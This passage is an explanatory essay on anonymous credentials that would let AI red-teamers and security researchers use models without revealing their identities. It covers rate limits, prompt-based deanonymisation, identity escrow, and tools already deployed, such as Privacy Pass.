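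Someone could also steal a credential. All copies produce the same pseudonym at a given company, so the thief can't use it to open thousands of accounts there, but he can get the researcher banned. The designers can limit the damage by capping use at, say, 100 sessions a day. The researcher's computer numbers each session from 0 to 99 and sends F(K, date, number) with a proof that the number is in range. A 101st session would have to repeat an earlier value, which the company would reject. Google's proposed system ties each credential to a phone's security chip, but the primer warns that one weak phone model could undermine the whole system.

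Paying with a card in her own name can identify a researcher despite these protections. Some proxies sell credit anonymously, and a university could pay for its researchers in bulk.

The issuer also remains a target for hackers. The European Union's age-checking app uses zero-knowledge proofs, but people have to set it up with an official ID or similar credential. Kolas (2026), in *Age Verification is an AI Cybersecurity Problem*, argues that such systems still hold valuable data earlier in the process. The objection is weaker for a university that vouches for its own staff, because it already holds their personnel records.

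The hardest problem is that prompts can identify their author. Pham and colleagues tested this with more than 175,000 real conversations. They treated the most recent quarter as anonymous and matched it to earlier conversations whose authors they knew. They used software to turn each conversation into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then looked for the closest match.

In a dataset of programmers working with AI coding tools, the attack correctly identified at least one conversation for 50–75% of about 30 known users. It did the same for up to 10% of 500 to 1,500 users of a general chatbot. Removing personal details and rewriting the text made almost no difference.

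Red-teamers may be more like the programmers, since they often work on one subject for weeks. But 30 people is a small group. The attack also needs earlier prompts under the researcher's name, so someone who had never used a named account would be harder to identify. Widely copied jailbreaks should also reveal less about a tester than prompts she wrote herself.

At the setting that produced these results, the attack also wrongly matched at least one conversation to a known user for up to 10% of the people who were not in the database. An investigator who relied on the attack could wrongly attribute a criminal's prompts to a researcher.

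### When investigators need a name

If someone uses a model to break into a hospital's network and demand a ransom, banning him is not enough, because the police need to find him. An AI company that knows him only as P can't identify him, and the issuer can only supply a list of everyone it approved. The police would still have other evidence, such as network addresses and the ransom payment, but anonymous credentials remove much of the audit trail that Wybitul considers the main benefit of ID checks.

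Cryptographers have designed credentials that reveal a name only under set conditions. In identity escrow, the researcher gives the company an encrypted copy of her name, with a proof that it matches the name checked by the credential's issuer. Five trustees might each hold part of the decryption key, and any three could together decrypt the name. The company could ban her without the trustees' help, but it would need three of them to identify her.

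Another design reveals the name automatically if she breaks a rule that software can check, such as the daily limit. Each session gives the company one point on a line:

y = u + r × x

Here u is a number that identifies the researcher, r is a secret number for that session, and x is a number the company picks at random. One point is consistent with every possible u, so it doesn't identify her. If she reuses a session number, the company gets a second point on the same line and can calculate u. This method needs no trustees, but nobody can use an equation to determine whether a prompt was part of a crime.

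Escrow therefore depends on people to apply the conditions, and those conditions can widen. A legislature might create escrow for terrorism cases, then extend it to fraud and copyright infringement. The new rules could expose researchers who opened their accounts under the old ones.

Palakodety (2025) argues in *The End Of Universal Lifelong Identifiers* that national identity systems such as US Social Security numbers relied on the assumption that linking records across fields would require consent or a court's permission. Laws now require people to give these numbers to employers, banks and health services, which makes the records easy to link. An escrow system would have stronger technical barriers, but a court could still order trustees in its own country to cooperate. Placing trustees in several countries would make that harder, and destroying their keys every year would limit how far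 back a new rule could reach.

### What is in use and what is still a proposal

Simple anonymous credentials are already common. Apple, Google and the internet company Cloudflare use Privacy Pass, mostly to let people skip tests that check whether they are human. Billions of people probably use it every day, according to *Anonymous credentials an illustrated primer part 2* (2026). Each token works once and proves only that its holder has a valid token. A company could use such tokens to admit vetted researchers, but the basic version has no lasting pseudonym that the company could ban.

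More capable systems are at an earlier stage. In April 2026, Google was still standardising its proposal for anonymous age checks. In January, Apple engineers published a draft for credentials that can be used a fixed number of times without one use being linked to another (Yun and Wood, 2026, *Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials Cryptography*). Personhood credentials are mainly a proposal, although Adler and colleagues point to a similar credential in British Columbia.

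Rosenberg (2024) explains in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs for Programmable Anonymity, Moderation, and Reputation* that anonymous credentials have spread far more slowly than end-to-end encryption, partly because they are hard to design and deploy. Companies also have little reason to build them while passport-scanning services are easy to buy. The published conditions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's cybersecurity programmes do not offer an anonymous alternative.

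Independent researchers also have to find an issuer. A prototype described in *πCreds* (Breckenridge, Fábrega and colleagues, 2026) might eventually help. It uses an AI model to examine data from a person's existing accounts, including email and code, and issues a credential based on what the model finds. A bug hunter could perhaps prove that companies had accepted her reports without revealing which reports they were. But she could also try to fool the model with misleading data, a risk that Breckenridge and colleagues are still studying.

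Vouching requires no new cryptography. An AI company and a university could start now by having the university assign each researcher a separate API key under a code number. The company could then ban one researcher without cutting off her colleagues or learning her name.
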